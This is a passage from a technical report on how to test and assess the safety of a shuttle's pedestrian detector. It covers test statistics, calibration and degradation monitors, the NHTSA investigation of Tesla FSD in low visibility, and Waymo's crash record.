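Retraining the detector with more examples of a confirmed weakness, which is the obvious repair, can make another weakness worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*) built a dataset of car images with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. In training, 95% of city cars had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant, beside them. Country cars had country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate on similar images. Its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when only the background was unusual, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were.

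The researchers then tried established repair methods. One resampled the training data to remove the link between the car and the object. The network stopped relying on the object, but its accuracy now fell by 60 points on unusual backgrounds, 3.9 times as much as before. A team that retested only the object would have concluded that the repair worked. When the same method used labels for both shortcuts, both drops were under 5 points, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known shortcut and combines them, kept accuracy at 96.7%, with drops of less than 3 points for either shortcut. But someone has to identify the shortcuts first. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some of them.

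In *HiBug2*, fixing one slice also improved accuracy on others that shared some of its tags, so several slices on a list may have the same cause. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight in training to images that fitted their hypothesis about partly hidden bicycles. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. Those scores cover only bicycles, so they don't show whether the detector got worse at detecting pedestrians.

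After a repair, the shuttle team therefore needs fresh cases of the same failure, such as new people with umbrellas on other evenings, because it used the old cases to design the repair. It also has to rerun all the earlier tests. Waymo also had to check a repair after it changed its software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no weak slices is reassuring only if it could have found one. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with 115 to 160 examples and one real weakness. When the error rate was 10 percentage points higher in the weak group, their method confirmed the weakness in less than 4% of simulations. Confirming it 80% of the time required a gap of at least 36 points. The shuttle's test set has only 100 pedestrians on rainy nights, so a search within that slice could easily overlook a serious problem with umbrellas.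 No method can find a weakness with wheelchairs if no wheelchairs appear in the recordings.

The team can measure how well its search finds weaknesses by planting some in the detector's output. Eyuboglu and colleagues used simulated predictions in some of their tests for a similar reason. For example, the team could delete a third of the boxes around people with umbrellas and give the altered results to a colleague who doesn't know what is missing. If the colleague finds only 7 of 20 planted weaknesses, the search would probably miss about two out of three real ones of the same size and kind.

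## How much testing supports a safety claim

The shuttle's detector must miss no more than 1 in 1,000 people in its path. Suppose the supplier repairs it, a search for unlisted failures finds nothing new, and the detector then misses no one in a fresh test. Whether that result supports the claim that the detector meets the limit depends on how many independent cases the test contained and where they came from.

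### Tests without a failure

If a detector misses a share *p* of people, its chance of finding all *n* people in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean test supports the claim that the miss rate is below *p* if a detector with a rate of *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For small *p*, this is close to 3/*p*.

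| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Shuttle requirement with this pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | Failing to pull away while a passenger waits behind the line |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | None |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | Braking for someone on the pavement |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Missing someone in the path |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Missing someone close to the front at a stop |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | None |

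At ten minutes a run, 2,995 track tests would take about 500 hours. Small tests support only weak claims. If the shuttle passed all 30 of its pairwise track tests, the university could claim a failure rate below 9.5%. The Toyota Camry that avoided AAA's dummy in all five night-time runs could still have a failure rate of 45%.

The 95% confidence means that a bad detector would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good before the test.

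Even a detector that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. The team can allow some misses and still support the same claim by testing about 4,740 cases with at most one miss, or 6,290 with at most two. But it has to choose the number of cases and the number of misses allowed before testing. If it plans 2,995 cases but extends the test to 4,740 when there is exactly one miss, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

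### What 20 misses in 100 can mean

The original detector missed 20 of 100 pedestrians on rainy nights. A standard way to find the true rates compatible with such a result is the Wilson interval, where *m* is the observed miss rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

*(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

With *m* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, this is (0.219 ± 0.081)/1.038, or about 13% to 29%. With that uncertainty alone, the expected miss rate for the planned route could be between 5.6% and 7.9%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases, so narrowing it to about two percentage points either way would take about 1,540 rainy-night pedestrians.

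Still, 100 cases are enough to show that this detector fails its pass mark, since even 13% is 130 times the permitted rate. Rejecting a bad detector usually takes far fewer tests than supporting a good one. If the true miss rate is 20%, a test with 14 people has a 96% chance of at least one miss. For a detector that meets the pass mark, that chance is at most 1.4%.

### Why video frames are not separate tests

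A supplier might offer video instead of track runs. If it has 100 clips of people stepping into the road, each 30 frames long, and the detector finds the person in all 3,000 frames, it seems to have met the requirement of 2,995 tests. But successive frames of the same person are not independent. The correlation ρ between results in the same clip measures how closely they are linked. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if every frame in a clip gives the same result. Then:

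*effective sample size = total frames / (1 + (frames per clip − 1) × ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same clip, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5) = 3,000/15.5, or about 194 independent tests. If there are no failures, 194 independent tests support a miss rate below about 1.5%, not below 0.1%. The supplier needs more clips, because adding frames to each clip hardly helps. With 300 frames in each clip, all 30,000 frames would be equivalent to about 199 independent tests.

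A perfect result also gives no way to estimate the correlation, because it contains no failures that could cluster. Counting each clip as one test is safer. The detector passes a clip if it finds the person while they are still at least 12 metres away, as the requirement specifies. If it passes 100 out of 100 clips, the result supports a claim that the miss rate is below 3%. Even that may be optimistic if many clips come from the same wet evening.

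Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for clustering by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the lowest confidence an assessor could justify in an error rate below 1% as failure-free results accumulate. If the assessor is certain that results are independent, this confidence keeps rising. If the assessor has some doubt, it rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long series without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

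### Failures too rare to test for

A few thousand independent tests are expensive but possible. Supporting a claim about death rates takes far more. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to fatal crashes. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

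That figure is a minimum. It holds only if nobody dies, every mile carries the same risk, neither the cars nor the conditions change, and the human rate is known exactly. If the cars do kill people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If their death rate is 20% lower, an 80% chance of showing that they are safer would take 11 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

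Aviation requirements are stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. Extrapolating from the bugs that testers have already fixed doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rate and found that, even if the trend held, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

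Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of statistics. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for *t₀* hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand.

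Combining several imperfect systems can lower the failure rate, but how much depends on how often they fail together. If the shuttle's camera and lidar each missed 1 person in 1,000 independently, both would miss only 1 in a million. But if fog or rain makes the lidar miss a tenth of the people the camera misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. In their example, separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run them for a century and probably never see it happen.

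These arguments don't rule out testing for a failure rate like 1 in 1,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their original paper and object to readers who took a fixed limit from it, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can do.

### Starting from earlier evidence

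Counting other evidence, such as design reviews and earlier tests, can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bayesian statistics uses this evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

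Suppose the university is confident to degree θ that the detector meets a strict engineering goal, a miss rate of at most ε. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the claimed limit *p*, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. After *n* tests without failure:

*confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence that the system is within the limit takes 830 tests if θ, the prior confidence that it meets the goal, is 90%, 3,270 if θ is 50%, and 5,710 if θ is 10%. The standard formula requires 2,995 tests, so prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if it is strong. The same holds for Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred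 times safer than people, and 476 million with 10%.

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A supplier's track record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone with no prior opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the shuttle's supplier would need to have built eight similar detectors in a row that each met the goal of 1 in 10,000. Showing that by testing alone takes nearly 30,000 failure-free tests per detector.

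After failures, the conservative method can require more testing than the classical calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while the classical calculation requires 5 billion. Salako and Muhammad found that if an assessor knows a monitor has failed once, but not whether it missed a hazard or gave a false alarm, the calculation can underestimate the further successes needed to restore confidence by a factor of a thousand. The shuttle team should therefore log missed people and needless stops separately.

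### Milder events and simulated ones

Counting events that happen more often than deaths also reduces the testing needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a vehicle matches the human rate takes 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Robotaxi crash records can therefore support claims about crashes long before they can support claims about deaths.

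Using crashes as evidence about deaths assumes that self-driving cars have about as many crashes per death as human drivers, who had about 174 reported crashes for each death. A car that never bumps into anything while parking but overlooks people on dark roads could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and cause just as many deaths. Crashes must also be counted the same way for both. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers but an estimated 382 in total, so a company that reports every scrape could look worse than human drivers only because they report fewer of their crashes. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on another popular proxy, a decline in how often safety drivers take over.

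Simulation can produce the rare events directly. In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions much more common than they really are, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

*failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over failed runs of (real frequency / simulated frequency)*

Suppose 1 crossing in 10,000 combines an unlit road, heavy rain and a black coat, and the team uses that combination in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each failure in those runs then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the shuttle fails 100 of those 500 runs and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Without importance sampling, the team would need 50,000 runs on average to see one failure.

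Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a validated simulation model or similarly detailed data. The team must know how often the combination really occurs, since the estimate would be five times too low if the true frequency were 1 in 2,000. The simulated shuttle must also fail as often as the real one. Importance sampling reduces testing only for dangers someone has already identified. The estimate treats ordinary crossings, which make up 99.99% of the total, as free of failures, but the 500 clean runs of ordinary crossings support only the claim that their failure rate is below 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate.

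Cheap computing allows many more ordinary test runs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubts then shift from the number of tests to the test equipment and the method for deciding whether a run has passed. For example, if the simulator renders rain inaccurately, three million runs will repeat the same error.

### After an update or a change of season

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one in use. Retraining can change a detector's behaviour, so an update weakens the case for counting earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and they see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

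Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence from one version of a car an assessor can carry over to the next. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. B can need more miles than A did because the assessor started out 90% confident that A met its strict goal, whereas the only prior belief about B is that it is probably no worse than A.

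Moving an unchanged vehicle into new conditions causes the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. They assume 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace only about 120 in the new one, and further driving in the old season adds less and less. The shuttle faces the opposite change, from a dry autumn to a wet winter, so the university can't assume that the new season is no more dangerous.

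A sample supports a claim only about the conditions it was drawn from, in the proportions in which they occurred. Suppose the team tests 2,995 people chosen at random from the planned route, and the detector finds them all. The result supports an average miss rate below 1 in 1,000 on that route. About 450 of those people would have been there on rainy nights, so for those nights the result supports only a miss rate below 7 in 1,000. If the pass mark has to hold separately by day, on dry nights and on rainy nights, the team needs 2,995 cases of each with no misses, 8,985 in total, and still has no evidence about snow. The team also cannot treat track tests chosen for their danger as a random sample of the route.

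### Required and measured failure rates

Safety standards sort functions into safety integrity levels, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the failure rates allowed at these levels with those of image classifiers. In IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, systems that act only on demand may fail about once in 10 uses at level 1, once in 100 at level 2, once in 1,000 at level 3 and once in 10,000 at level 4. On this scale, the shuttle's pass mark for people in its path corresponds to level 3. The original detector just reaches level 2 by day. It reaches level 1 on dry nights, with a miss rate of 8.75%, but does not reach level 1 on rainy nights.

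For systems in continuous use, the standards limit failures per hour, and the gap between required and achieved reliability is wider. The car industry's levels range from about one failure in a million hours to one in 100 million. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours. The best classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one in 100 images, even when testers counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right. That comparison is harsh, because one wrong frame rarely causes an accident and the levels apply to whole functions rather than single components. Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts if the parts are independent enough.

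Lohn also degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blur, darkness and small snow-like patches, each at ten strengths. The accuracy of five networks mostly declined gradually, and Lohn concludes that such networks are less brittle than people often say. This gives limited support to a safety claim, because the networks' error rates were already too high on clean images. Those networks are old, but the newer YOLO11m detector also missed labelled people in street scenes too often for even level 1, both by day and at night.

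Lohn proposes setting tolerable failure rates for different degrees of departure from the training data and estimating how often each degree of departure will occur. For the shuttle, the original detector's misses on rainy nights alone would bring the miss rate for the whole route to 3%, thirty times the limit.

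## Testing whether the system notices that it cannot see

A detector that misses one pedestrian in five on rainy nights might still be usable if an alarm warned the safety driver of each miss. To keep unannounced misses on those nights to 1 in 1,000, the alarm would have to sound for 99.5% of the detector's misses (0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001), and the driver would have to respond every time. Supporting the 99.5% figure would take 598 independent cases in which the detector missed someone, with the alarm coming in time in all of them.

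A supplier may make a weaker claim: that the detector's confidence scores are accurate, that it passes difficult cases to a person, that it recognises unfamiliar inputs, or that it detects when a camera is blinded. Each claim needs its own test, because a system can do well on one and badly on the others.

### What confidence scores leave out

A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the boxes are right, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 really contain a person. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the boxes into groups by score and averages the mismatches:

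*calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of boxes × |average confidence − share correct|)*

Suppose 60% of the shuttle's boxes have an average confidence of 0.95 and the other 40% have an average of 0.60. By day, 95% of the first group and 60% of the second are correct, so the calibration error is zero. On rainy nights, the confidence stays the same, but only 80% of the first group and 45% of the second are correct. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

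This measure covers only the boxes the detector draws. A pedestrian without a box has no confidence score, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss most of the people in front of it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a detector that was trained on one driving dataset and tested on another. Only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects.

Selective prediction uses the model's confidence to decide which cases it handles and which go to a person. Testers measure coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and the error rate on those cases. Suppose an X-ray model makes 60 errors on 1,000 images, and 45 of them are among the 200 images it is least sure of, which go to a radiologist. Coverage is 80%, and the error rate on the remaining images is 15/800, or 1.9%, down from 6%. At a second hospital, the model makes 120 errors on 1,000 images, but the 200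 it passes on include only 24 of them, as many as a random 200 would on average. The error rate on the rest is 96/800, or 12%, the same as if the model had kept every image.

Confidence often fails together with accuracy because both come from the same internal features. If rain blurs the outline that a detector uses to recognise a person, the blur also lowers the confidence score of the box around that person, often so far that the detector reports no box. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong when the cue is present but no longer predicts the right answer. For example, the pneumonia model that recognised hospitals could give a healthy patient a high score because of a metal token.

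Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't remove the problem, because engineers usually fit the adjustment to familiar data. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a separate model estimated the probability that each box was real. Its calibration error on ordinary driving images was only 0.11 percentage points. But in real fog, when it gave boxes a probability of about 9%, 17% of them were real. The same study cites work on synthetic fog in which recalibration cut one measure of calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the box positions less accurate.

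The shuttle team should therefore measure calibration separately in each condition, using recordings from places that are not in the detector's training data. Li and Oluwadare's brain-scan models looked almost perfectly calibrated only when the test included patients from the training data.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

A detector usually discards boxes below a fixed confidence threshold. Since scores fall in bad weather, an obvious remedy is to lower the threshold in those conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, does this with conformal risk control, a method that uses a set of labelled images to guarantee a limit on the average miss rate for similar images.

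The team chooses a miss budget α, such as 20%, and collects *n* labelled images from one kind of weather. For each possible threshold, it computes the average share of objects missed per image. It then takes the highest threshold for which:

*(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α*

The extra 1 counts as one more image on which the detector misses everything. This adds a safety margin that shrinks as *n* grows. With 100 images and a 20% limit, the detector may miss at most 19.2% on the labelled images. The expected share missed on a new image is then at most 20%, if the new image can be treated as a random draw from the same source.

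The researchers applied this to the YOLOv8x detector without retraining it. They used DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, and the larger BDD100K driving dataset:

| Images | Misses without separate thresholds | Misses with separate thresholds | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, four kinds of bad weather | 25.1% in fog, with one threshold for all four | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
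| BDD100K, night | 28% to 36%, with a threshold set on clear days | Within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

The method worked as promised, but at night it produced an average of 117 false alarms per frame. If one in a hundred of those fell in the shuttle's path, the shuttle would face more than one phantom obstacle per frame on average. Medical detectors can have the same problem. The study cites a lung-scan detector that found 91% of the nodules on which at least three doctors agreed, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On a set that included nodules on which fewer doctors agreed, it produced 118 false alarms per scan.

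A budget of 20% is also far above the shuttle's limit of 0.1%. The formula requires at least 999 labelled images for a budget that small, even if the detector misses nothing on them. In practice no threshold would be low enough, because YOLOv8x missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when the researchers kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. Lowering the threshold can't recover any of those objects that are close enough to matter.

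The guarantee is an average over images and over every kind of object, so a detector can meet it by finding nearly all the cars while missing many pedestrians. The guarantee also assumes that the fog the system encounters in use resembles the fog in the labelled images. When conditions differ, the bound loosens by an amount that depends on the size of the difference, which the team usually can't measure in advance. The system must also identify the weather before it can choose a threshold, and the researchers' own attempts to do this from camera images did not reliably pick out fog.

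They therefore propose that the operator choose the exchange rate between the two kinds of error instead. If avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, the system should keep a box whenever:

*probability that the box is real ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)*

With λ = 10, the new rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. Separate weather thresholds did no better than a single one on this combined penalty for misses and false alarms, scoring between 0.98 and 1.03 times the single threshold's penalty. They reduced misses in bad weather mainly by accepting more false alarms. The new rule doesn't need a weather label, but the researchers have not yet carried out the planned step that would add a guaranteed miss rate.

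### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor gives each image a strangeness score, meant to be higher for images unlike the training data. Testers often report the score's AUC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A more practical measure is the false-alarm rate on familiar images when the alarm is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

There is a mathematical limit to what such a monitor can learn. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study programs that train only on familiar data. They call the detection of unfamiliar data learnable if a program given enough familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best performance its family of models allows, for any unfamiliar data within a specified range. They prove that detection is not learnable in this sense if the range is unrestricted or, under some further assumptions,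 if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Fang and colleagues prove that no program can learn, from training photographs alone, a monitor that works for every surprise. Two towns could supply identical training photographs but differ in the strange things that turn up later. The program would have to build the same monitor for both, though the best monitor for one town may be poor for the other. Fang and colleagues also prove that the task is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the models are flexible enough. Their result does not rule out a monitor that works for a particular surprise, such as snow.

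Benchmarks also show that subtle differences are the hardest to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares such monitors on networks trained on ImageNet. Treating low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar gave an AUC of about 0.85 on images very different from ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures, and about 0.76 on images of similar-looking categories. ASH, a method that removes most of a network's internal signals before computing the score, raised the first figure to about 0.96 but the second only to about 0.78. A pedestrian in a rain poncho is closer to the harder group. The shuttle team should ask which unfamiliar images the supplier used, because a high score on textures or cartoons is weak evidence that the monitor will detect a poncho as unfamiliar.

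The shuttle needs a separate check on whether its cameras can see, because a check for unfamiliar images can miss poor visibility. Fog could be familiar, if the training images included plenty of it, and still hide everyone more than ten metres away. Conversely, a camel on a sunny campus road would be unfamiliar but clearly visible.

### A monitor for degraded images

A sensor-degradation monitor looks for signs such as glare, low contrast or dirt on the lens. Its two basic measures are the share of degraded frames it catches and the share of good frames on which it raises a false alarm. Suppose the shuttle's monitor catches 95% of degraded frames, raises false alarms on 5% of good ones, and 1% of all frames are degraded. This is what happens in 100,000 frames:

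| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded frames | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good frames | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms are true, or about 16%, and one degraded frame in twenty still passes without an alarm. At ten frames a second, the 100,000 frames cover less than three hours of driving. False alarms would occur every two seconds on average, so drivers would soon stop taking the monitor seriously.

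So few of the alarms are true mainly because degraded frames are rare. On a foggy morning when half of the frames are degraded, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A supplier can therefore make a monitor look precise by testing it on a dataset with many foggy frames. In ordinary weather, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of its alarms to be true.

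Requiring five alarm frames in a row before warning the driver would remove most isolated false alarms. It would be less effective against false alarms caused by low sun on a wet road, which can last several seconds, and it would delay every true warning by nearly half a second.

The timing of the 50 uncaught frames also matters. If they are scattered, each gap lasts a tenth of a second and the monitor raises the alarm on the next frame. If they are consecutive, the shuttle drives blind for five seconds, which is 28 metres at its normal speed. Testers should therefore count episodes, such as one entry into a fog bank, and record whether the alarm came in each one and how late it was. On a closed track, they can safely produce these episodes by spraying the lens, driving towards a low sun or covering part of the camera.

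They also need to compare the alarms with the detector's misses. A monitor may flag 95% of the frames that people label as foggy but raise no alarm in light drizzle that makes the detector miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. The most important safety measure is the share of pedestrians whom the detector misses without a timely alarm.

### Whether the driver has time to respond

An alarm is timely only if the driver can still stop. Suppose the monitor needs half a second to confirm that the view is degraded and the driver another 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake. At 5.6 m/s, with the same gentle braking as before:

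*distance needed = speed × (monitor delay + driver's response) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)* = 16.7 + 7.7 = 24.4 metres

The shuttle was required to detect pedestrians at 12 metres, so a warning at that distance is much too late. In fog that hides everyone beyond 12 metres, the driver could stop in time only if the shuttle were travelling at about 11 km/h or less. If the monitor applied the brakes itself, with the usual half-second braking delay, the shuttle would need 13.3 metres to stop from its normal speed.

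The 2.5 seconds is an assumption the team has to test. An engineer waiting for the alarm will respond much faster than a safety driver who isn't expecting one. The team should give unannounced alarms to real drivers on ordinary shifts, on a closed road or with a second person ready to intervene, and plan for the slow responses rather than the average. Higher speeds leave even less margin, since a car at 100 km/h covers 69 metres in 2.5 seconds, before its driver has touched the brakes.

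### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public record of a dispute over such warnings concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

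On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

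FSD relies entirely on cameras to observe the road. The alleged defect is in the software meant to recognise when those cameras cannot see well enough, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced this software when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

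Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original monitor and the updated one.

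Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. If a timely alert leads a driver to take over safely, there is no crash to report, so the record leaves out the monitor's successes. Some failures may be missing too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Many of them are questions that a shuttle operator could put to its own supplier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for:

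- the time from when an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until the driver gets an alert;
- the conditions that the system can't recognise at all;
- the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and how much of its training and test data contains fog, glare or dust;
- any increase in misses after Tesla changed the software to reduce false alarms and needless braking;
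- drivers' measured reaction times when they have to intervene.

The agency also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. It says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", imply more capability than the system has. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title is not evidence of its conclusions.

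Most of Tesla's detailed defence is not public either. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that releasing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a later response has no public version. CKOM reports that in other proceedings over FSD, Tesla has argued that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. That argument depends on the driver noticing the problem, which is hard if the car gives no sign that its cameras can't see clearly.

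Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed at the time, and that cameras alone would be safer because ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results behind that claim and for the hardware and software versions that include the change.

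Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August and the latest official step on record, extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. These include the answers on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The answers on alert delays, the monitor's error counts and drivers' reaction times were still due on 12 August.

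Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a first group of customers in November. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, better speed control in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving modes. They list no change to the low-visibility warnings.

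## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or refuse

People disagree about what to do with a system that has an excellent average record but fails at something basic. Some think the record outweighs a few odd failures. Critics reply that failing a basic task shows the record can't be extrapolated. Others would accept even a weak model if it works in a narrow domain and an independent safeguard catches its errors. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a good test of all these views because it publishes a long crash record and has recalled its software for several basic failures.

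### The case for trusting the average

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. For the first two rows, Waymo publishes percentages and differences, from which these approximate counts follow:

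| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

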